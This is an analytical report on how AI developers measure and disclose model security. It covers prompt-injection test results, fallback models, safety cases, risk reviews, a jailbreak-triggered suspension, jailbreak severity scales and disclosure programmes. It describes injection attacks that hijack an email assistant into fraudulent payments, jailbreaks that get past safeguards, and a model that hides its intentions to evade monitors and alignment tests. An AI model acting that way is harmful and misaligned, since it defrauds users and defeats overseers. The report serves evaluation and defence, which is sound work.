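Neither bound covers new attacks. Anthropic developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to later models. The attacks weren't obsolete, since they still worked on some of those models when those models ran without safeguards, but nobody had adjusted them to defeat auto mode. The zero is evidence that auto mode stops these attacks, but much weaker evidence that it will stop an attacker who studies it.

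### An older model answered many of the requests

When a misuse classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older Claude model can answer instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. In September the fallback model was Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Text planted by an attacker can look like a cybersecurity request, so the classifiers often intervened during the injection tests. The next table separates the results. The 89% and the approximate browser counts are calculated from other figures in the card.

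| Test, without added protection | Share an older model answered | Successes when an older model answered | Successes when Fable 5.1 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| External benchmark | 23% | 1 of 1,653 | 4 of 5,471 |
| Coding | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | About 64% | About 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Computer use | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Browser use | 16% | 21 of about 176 | 8 of about 924 |

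The headline coding rate of 9.26% thus almost entirely measures Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks in both coding tests came through the fallback, as did 21 of the 29 in the browser test. The fallback made no visible difference on the external benchmark, and Anthropic concludes that fallbacks don't reduce robustness there. The coding and browser results show that this conclusion doesn't extend to other attacks.

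The cybersecurity classifier is meant to stop users from misusing a powerful model, but in these tests it also made hijacking more likely by passing requests to a more vulnerable model. Testing the model and the classifier separately would not reveal this effect. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and is working on how its classifiers interact.

The zeros don't show that Fable 5.1 is immune on its own. The classifiers didn't choose requests at random, and they may have removed the most dangerous ones, leaving Fable 5.1 with those in which the attack was weak. The zeros also come from the same 40 scenarios, so the 3/n rule can't give a reliable bound from 369 or 2,826 requests. Measuring the model's own performance would require running every attack against it with the fallback switched off.

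For a customer who also receives the fallback, 9.26% is still the relevant figure for that attacker. But the customer needs to know what the figure measures, because it could change sharply without any change to Fable 5.1 if Anthropic replaces Opus 4.8 as the fallback or adjusts the classifier to intervene less often. A profile should therefore name both models in its configuration entry and list a change to the fallback as a reassessment trigger.

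### A setting with the wrong label

Many models can reason at length before they answer, which Anthropic calls thinking. Earlier Anthropic cards included results for Claude 5 models "without thinking". Gray Swan later discovered that those runs had used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason. The default had changed, and the testers had not set the option. Anthropic disclosed the error in the Fable 5.1 card and published results with the correct settings.

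The label mattered because thinking can greatly change robustness. In the corrected computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with thinking and 3.57% without it, or about twenty times as often. A buyer who planned to run the model without thinking and relied on a mislabelled result could have expected far more protection than it would provide. Fable 5.1's figures are unaffected, because customers can't turn its thinking off and Gray Swan tested it only with thinking on.

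An automatic check that compares the reported setting with the run's logs might have caught this mistake. A second tester might also have caught it, if they had set the option explicitly. A form with a required field for the thinking setting would not have prevented it, because the field was filled in with the wrong value.

### Comparing one card with another

Readers can usefully compare the September figures within a single test, with the same attacker and safeguards, if they allow for chance. Of 2,800 computer-use attempts against each model, two succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5 with thinking, which Anthropic rightly treats as indistinguishable. In the first coding test, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 without thinking rose from 0.15% to 0.20% when probes were added, or from about 12 successes in 8,000 attempts to 16. Chance is a more plausible explanation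 for this rise than harm from the probes.

Comparisons between Anthropic's own cards are much less reliable. In July, The Decoder reported that attackers with 15 tries on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5. The September card gives 4.8% and 6.5% for the same two models, because Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results and begun to count answers from fallback models. Fable 5.1's 1.0% is half the July figure for Opus 5, but about a fifth of the Opus 5 figure on the same test.

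In July, The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers, after no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were independent and typical, the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds would be 2.3%. In September's browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven of 110 scenarios when Anthropic turned off the safeguards, and in none with auto mode on.

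Coding figures have changed even more. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that analysed the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks with 200 attempts per scenario. In September, Fable 5's rate in the first coding test was 9.70%, also with 200 attempts. Counting fallbacks can't easily explain the whole increase, because Opus 4.8, which answered 99% of those requests, had a rate of only 2.09% in June. Gray Swan may also have changed the attacker or the scenarios, so the percentages alone can't show whether the product became less safe.

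The external benchmark is the September card's best comparison between companies because it tests models from several developers against the same kinds of attack. The strongest model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others fell between 24% and 53%. But the test conditions differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protection designed for prompt injection, while other companies' models may have had extra safeguards in their public services. Qwen 3.8 was also not tested on computer use, where most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred. A gap as large as 1% versus 24% probably reflects a real difference in robustness despite these problems, but a gap of a few points might not.

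The card covers several profile fields well: the attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards. It also identifies the system that actually answered, though the reader needs some effort to work this out. The results tables rank models without accounting for the margin of error. The card states no pass mark for its injection tests, so the reader can see that 2.05% is lower than 9.26% but not whether Anthropic would have withheld the product at some higher rate.

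Newer models have already made these figures out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new model's cybersecurity classifier blocked about 60% fewer requests than its predecessor's in early testing. Blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

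Because of this change, the September coding rates can't be assumed to hold for Fable 5.2. If the classifier also intervenes less often during injection attacks, the new model will handle more of them itself. The rates could fall, since Opus 4.8 was the weak point, or the new model could fail against attacks that Fable 5.1 never had to handle. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but that assurance concerns misuse in cybersecurity and biology, not injection attacks.

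The same caution applies to a buyer choosing between Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The 9.2% is for Gemini 3.7 Flash and the Fable rates are for Fable 5.1, so neither is a result for a model the buyer is considering. The buyer can use percentages from the three companies' cards to rank the models only if the surface, attacker, number of attempts and active safeguards match. Otherwise, the buyer would learn more by running the same attacks against all three products, each with the permissions it would have in use.

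## The case for an argued risk report

Even a buyer who ran identical attacks against three products would learn only their attack success rates, not their risks. Suppose 1,000 emails with hidden instructions reach a company's AI assistant in a year, 1% of them work, and each success leads the assistant to make a fraudulent payment of $20,000. The expected loss is $200,000. If a clerk who checks payments stops nine out of ten bad ones, the expected loss falls to $20,000, although the success rate is still 1%. If criminals learn that the attack pays and send 100,000 emails, the expected loss rises to $2 million even with the clerk.

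Supporters of an argued risk report want the developer to make this kind of calculation openly. The developer must estimate who would attack, what resources an attack takes, how much harm it does and what other obstacles attackers face. A form could record each estimate, but readers would have no reason to believe the numbers without an argument for them.

### How a safety case is built

A safety case is the most formal version of such an argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm.

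The top claim names the system, a class of harm and a threshold that the risk will not exceed. Sub-claims are smaller statements that together imply the top claim. Evidence, such as a test result or an expert's judgement, supports each of the smallest sub-claims. The developer also lists its assumptions and the known defeaters, which are statements that would break a step of the argument if true. A critic can then attack one step, and everyone can see which conclusions depend on it.

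Clymer and colleagues consider misuse attempts lasting more than two weeks by novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The main measurement is how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and the developer hires a group of attackers, called a red team, to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each member succeeds with over time. Banning members' accounts would disrupt the test, so the developer adds penalty time for each ban they would have received, based on a separate test of how long an attacker would need to get a new account.

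A model then converts those times into expected damage per year:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The risk that the assistant adds is R with the assistant minus R without it. Safeguards reduce this difference by slowing attackers down. An attacker who needs r requests and can make Q a day takes r/Q days with an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the same chance of success takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion.

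### A small case for misuse safeguards

Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 novices try to build ransomware each year and each success costs victims $1 million. An attacker makes two requests a day, and anyone who persists for 60 requests succeeds.

| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Damage per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 4 | $4 million | None |
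| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40 | $40 million | $36 million |
| Safeguards that take 50 days to evade | 80 | 5 | $5 million | $1 million |
| The same safeguards after a new jailbreak cuts evasion to 10 days | 40 | 25 | $25 million | $21 million |

The developer's top claim is that the assistant adds no more than $2 million a year in ransomware damage. The case for this claim, simplified from Clymer and colleagues' outline, has five sub-claims.

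| Sub-claim | Evidence | Known defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Only novices could gain enough from the assistant to push the added damage over $2 million | Expert review of capability tests | Experienced criminals also gain from it |
| Evasion takes a novice at least 50 days | Red-team times, plus penalties for bans | Real attackers are more skilled than the red team |
| Only five novices in 200 would persist for 80 days | Expert estimates | Attackers are more patient than experts think |
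| The developer will notice a new jailbreak and respond before the damage passes the threshold | Continuous red-teaming and a commitment to act within a month | The harm arrives faster than the response |
| The safeguards stay on | Company policy and access controls | Some setting switches them off |

The fourth sub-claim needs its own calculation. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets almost any request past the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. A developer that could respond within a month would therefore be quick enough.

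This reasoning doesn't apply to the email assistant. A hidden instruction can cause harm in seconds, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem. A supplier would have to rely on limits already in place when the attack arrives, such as requiring a person to approve each payment.

The third sub-claim is the weakest. If 12 novices rather than five would persist for 80 days, the assistant adds $8 million and the top claim is false. In the published example, expert assessment is also the only evidence for the model's assumptions and for most of its inputs. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and concede that some of its assumptions are false. A developer can, however, choose cautious values. A regulator can see from the structure which number to dispute, but the structure doesn't improve the estimate.

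The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a less demanding route that doesn't require a numerical model. The Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, advises developers to first turn a policy into a requirement. For example, "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks". The developer also states which attackers and assumptions the requirement covers. It then describes its safeguards, including the measures that will keep them effective over time, and gathers evidence that they work. Outsiders either produce this evidence or check it. The developer plans regular reassessments, then decides whether all of this justifies the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to. The Institute also sees value in showing this justification to outside critics and publishing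 a version of it, redacted if necessary.

### Two layers that each miss 10%

Developers usually combine several safeguards, and their claims about residual risk often depend on how the safeguards work together. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks and a second check, applied to whatever gets through, also misses 10% of attacks when tested alone. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

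If the failures are independent, the second factor is 10% and the combined miss rate is 1%. If the second check misses exactly the same attacks as the first, that factor is 100% and the combined rate is 10%, so the second check adds nothing. Between these extremes, the combined rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. Even a weak correlation of 0.2 gives 2.8%, almost three times the rate for independent checks.

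A tester can't distinguish these cases by testing the two layers separately. The tester has to run the same attacks against both and count how many of the first layer's misses the second one catches. Even then, an adaptive attacker may easily find messages that both layers miss if the developer trained them on similar examples.

A single setting can also disable several layers at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons, and it logs what they flag for review. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended for internal use turned off both measures on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with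 another model and had staff read the 62 high-risk ones that it couldn't attribute to its own teams or red-teaming exercises. It found no clearly concerning misuse. Anyone who multiplied the miss rates of blocking and review would still have badly underestimated the risk on those platforms.

Extra layers can also block more legitimate requests. If each of two layers wrongly blocks 5% of them, together they block between 5% and 10%. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a reply in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that missing very few dangerous biology requests means blocking many harmless ones, and that competitors advertise their looser filters. An argued report can explain how the developer chose to balance missed dangerous requests against blocked harmless ones.

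### Anthropic's risk reports

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt at a full argument of this kind about real models in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a catastrophe. They called it a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it was below a preset level. That is candid, but it gives up the acceptance criterion of a safety case, which fails if the risk is above its threshold. A developer writing a risk report can always raise the estimate instead.

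Anthropic now publishes such a report every three to six months, under the safety policy version it adopted in February 2026. Each report covers threats, evidence, safeguards and past decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the arrangement ultimately depends on trust because Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and deals with catastrophic harm, but its form would also suit smaller risks, such as a leaked payroll. The section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, contains eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that existing safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. The seventh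 is that Anthropic has considered enough threats. The report then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

A claim of completeness like the seventh is useful because someone can refute it. Anthropic's February report left out the contractor platforms. After finding the gap, Anthropic revised its assessment of the risk that its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The classifiers still blocked as much as before wherever they were running, so a table of attack success rates would have been the same before and after the discovery. This is probably the best practical evidence for an argued report, although Anthropic found the gap only after it had published its first assessment.

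### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

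The reasons for the conclusion matter here as much as the conclusion itself. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much damage, that reassurance no longer holds once a more capable model is released, even if every safeguard works as well as before. Anthropic has released stronger models since July, and METR's agreement doesn't automatically apply to them.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before the company gave METR staff much wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and did not change its conclusions.

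In May, METR (2026) had been harsher about another part of the February report, which covered the risk of AI automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked that AI might greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

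The same thing happened in milder form in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

So METR accepted all three conclusions but disputed part of the argument for each. A reviewer can do this only if the developer has set out its reasons. Anyone who reads only the verdict, that METR agrees the risk is low, misses most of what METR found.

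### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI announced in November that it too had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for a model: research, use by employees, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

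During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own alignment. A safety case suits this changing balance because, unlike a single list of safeguards, it can state which safeguard each conclusion depends on at each stage.

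OpenAI wants several layers so that the others can help if one fails. It says a July incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, showed why sandboxing alone is not enough. The 10% calculation applies to these layers as well. OpenAI's monitors work best when a model states its intentions in its written reasoning. A model that learned to hide its intentions could, for that reason, both do well on alignment tests and get past the monitors. A convincing safety case would need evidence about such shared causes of failure, as well as a result for each layer.

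In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure that OpenAI's earlier plan to require safety cases for training new models would be enough, but he thought that the plan, if fully implemented, would be far ahead of current practice. A safety case that only OpenAI's own committees see may improve the company's decisions, but it gives a buyer or regulator nothing to check.

### Buried premises and poor comparisons

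Prose can easily hide a weak premise, even from its author. The miscounted survey answer was a small error, but METR caught it only by checking the report's figures carefully, which few buyers would do. Numbered claims help because a reader can go straight to the one that looks doubtful. They don't help much with a premise the developer never wrote down, such as the assumption in February that the contractor platforms didn't matter.

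An argument is also no better than the tests it relies on, though fluent reasoning may make a reader forget this. Anthropic wrote in November that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

The more serious weakness is that argued reports are hard to compare. Between February and August, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating to allow for uncertainty after recent incidents. Readers who saw only the ratings might conclude that the models had become more dangerous. If the meaning of a rating can change within one company in six months, a buyer can't assume that "low" means the same thing at Anthropic and at a competitor. Two safety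 cases are also hard to rank if they use different thresholds and cover different attackers and kinds of harm.

Supporters of argued reports reasonably reply that an argument can include profiles as evidence. In the ransomware case, the sub-claim about evasion could cite a profile of the red-team tests. Readers could compare that profile with another developer's even if the two arguments had nothing else in common. The developer would then use the argument to explain why 50 days is enough, which the profile can't show.

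The two views are largely compatible on content. A developer could publish both an argument and a profile, and an argument is hard to check without a profile to support it. The two documents would still compete for a small supplier's time. The views also differ over what a reader should see first, and the answer depends partly on whether readers make better decisions with a form than with prose.

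They also differ over who should draw the conclusion. A frontier developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge the total risk and should publish its reasons. The email assistant's supplier can't fully judge that risk because it doesn't know whether a customer will connect the assistant to a newsletter archive or to the payment system. Only the customer can complete the argument, and for that it needs the supplier's rates and test conditions more than the supplier's opinion that the risk is low.

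## The case for grading weaknesses and telling overseers more than the public

Details that help a customer use the email assistant safely can also help someone attack it. If the supplier writes that nobody has tested calendar invitations, a careful customer switches them off, but an attacker tries them first. Publishing an example of a hidden instruction that the mail filter misses would be even more dangerous, at least until the supplier has fixed the filter.

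Supporters of limited publication would tell the public how serious a weakness is, but give the method only to people who can fix it or who supervise the developer. Even critics of the present secrecy accept part of this argument. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, warn that if someone posts a powerful jailbreak on social media, others can use it to extract dangerous information before the developer responds. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

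Overseers also need to know what an attacker gains from a weakness, which the attack success rate doesn't show. A jailbreak that works once in 50 attempts but produces a new way into hospital computers is far more serious than one that works every time but produces only information found in any textbook. In June 2026, a dispute about the severity of a single jailbreak kept a leading model offline for nearly three weeks.

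### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had looser cybersecurity safeguards, to only a few trusted organisations. The later 5.1 versions were split the same way. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

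The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of both models to every country and to all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

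Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, gave the government's reason as a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the jailbreak.

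Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) quotes a company statement that described the vulnerabilities as simple and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, it would essentially stop all new releases. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, took a similar view in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026), saying that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Her view is useful support, though Anthropic had chosen her to read the report.

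In a letter on 14 June, more than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the order and called for an open and scientific process for assessing such risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic*). Company staff and officials negotiated for two weeks. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted partners. Lutnick wrote that the company had worked with the government to address the risks, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

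By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, which would mean a tenth as many misses as 99%. The classifier also blocks more coding and debugging requests that are harmless. In the CyberScoop article, Christopher Padilla, a former head of export administration, welcomed the outcome but called the government's policymaking "ad hoc".

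Officials were largely asking whether anyone could get past the safeguards, while Anthropic was asking what an attacker gained by doing so. An attacker can get past them and gain little, because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin and argues that the Amazon technique reached only requests within that margin. A universal jailbreak would be far worse, and Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5.

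Anthropic's best evidence came from giving the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. This shows that the Amazon researchers had obtained nothing that other models couldn't produce. It doesn't by itself rule out the government's more reasonable worry, that the technique would also have worked on harder tasks.

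### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic then published a draft scale for grading such findings, which it had begun developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

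| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Common tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
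| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a jailbreak's provisional level, unless its capability gain is zero. In that case, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Without this rule, a well-known jailbreak that extracts useless information could get a high grade.

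The assessor may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon, one that becomes worse when combined with another open weakness, and a single output that is dangerous by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. A developer that wants a lower grade therefore has to defend a lower score on one of the axes. The obvious choice is capability gain, because a zero there determines the grade regardless of the other scores.

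Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging component. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The assessor would then have scored the other axes and reached a serious grade. If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer, the gain is zero because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, so the assessor stops at CJS-0.

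A weakness's grade can fall as public tools improve, so it needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison. Without the list, a reader who sees "CJS-3, June" can't tell in December whether the weakness is still serious. The falling grade also supports temporary secrecy, since a technique that would be dangerous to publish now may be harmless once public tools have caught up.

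On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would probably have scored zero for capability gain and so been rated CJS-0. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and the rule that a zero for capability gain ends the scoring would have decided the dispute in the company's favour. The rule is still sensible, but governments and rival developers have good reason to want a say in how assessors apply it.

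### Scores for software flaws and a rival scale

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposed CJS to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. CVSS gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage results. Log4Shell received a 10 and still has it, because an unpatched server is as exposed now as it was in 2021. CJS instead measures how much a jailbroken model adds to what attackers already have. A security team would be making a serious mistake if it left its servers unpatched because a finding about Log4Shell was rated CJS-0.

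Jailbreak scores can also differ from one another. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme for AI models, calculates its own score in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* as

J = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

where V is the share of developers affected, M the share of models affected, R the share of harmful subjects on which the technique works, and F the average quality of the harmful output. In its worked example, a jailbreak affects three of five developers and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and has an output quality of 80%. It scores 6.95. Nothing in the formula asks whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere, so a jailbreak with a score of 6.95 could still be CJS-0. 0DIN uses its score to sort the hundreds of reports it receives each month.

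In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it uses nearly the same four axes as Anthropic's scale, each scored from zero to three, and also makes capability gain the deciding factor. The outlet found the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that one came from the other. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, so the industry does not yet have an agreed scale.

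Both proposals have a weakness in how they measure capability gain. If the comparison includes rival models with poor safeguards, one careless developer lowers the grades for jailbreaks of other developers' models. Those grades fairly measure what a particular jailbreak adds, but they could fall across the industry while attackers became more capable. A regulator who followed only the grades would miss this.

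Both scales also omit indirect prompt injection. For the email assistant, a supplier would need to define its own severity levels, perhaps ranging from forwarding a newsletter to forwarding the payroll.

### Coordinated disclosure and bug bounties

Coordinated disclosure is security researchers' long-standing compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. Someone who finds a software flaw tells the vendor privately and agrees to wait, typically for a few months, before publishing, so that the vendor can fix it. The vendor cannot suppress the finding indefinitely, and the deadline gives it a reason to fix the flaw. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has taken reports of flaws, passed them to every affected vendor and published advisories once fixes were out.

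Bug bounties pay researchers, but often require a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must be accepted into the company's programme, sign the agreement and submit findings for grading against criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. A competitor may therefore never learn of a jailbreak that also works on its own model.

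After the suspension, Anthropic opened a different, unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing, and warn other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risks does, and it is hard to see another reason for being less open about biological-weapons jailbreaks once the weakness has been fixed.

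Other developers offer less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. Developers may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence.

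Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let developers keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but would allow researchers to describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a deadline. They would also exempt warnings to governments and other affected developers from confidentiality. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse that grades every report by the same criteria, alerts all affected developers at once, and publishes, for each model, the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time taken to fix them. Those statistics would be of little use to an attacker but could help a buyer avoid a supplier that leaves serious weaknesses open for months.

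Parts of this system exist. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, sends reports about AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's process, though developers still have to respond. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* explains that the Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share jailbreaks and other weaknesses with one another. This sharing may protect customers of several companies at once, but it gives those customers no information.

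### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Anthropic cites a long-standing view among security specialists that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, and notes that the US government has taken the same position. It concedes that attackers sometimes build working exploits from public reports or from the fixes. This experience comes from ordinary software and applies only partly to AI models.

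Publishing a weakness after fixing it should expose fewer people in AI than in other software, because a developer that runs its own model can protect all its customers at once. When a software vendor issues a fix, attackers can still exploit everyone who hasn't installed it. But nobody can recall a model whose weights are free to download, and a fix for a jailbreak is rarely complete. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Anthropic's two weeks of work on the Amazon technique support their view in one narrow case, though the fix also blocked harmless requests.

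The most informative evidence comes from a test of published attack techniques. FAR.AI, which Gleave heads, combined more than 60 of them into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 249 of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of more than $14,200.

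Both sides can cite these results. Publicly known techniques were enough to break two leading models cheaply, which is what supporters of secrecy fear, but two other developers had evidently built defences that withstood the same techniques. The test can't show how many attacks criminals would have found on their own, or whether the stronger developers learned from the publications. It does suggest that publication is most harmful when a developer fails to act on it. Private reports don't solve that problem, as SpaceXAI's automated reply shows, while a publication deadline at least puts pressure on the developer.

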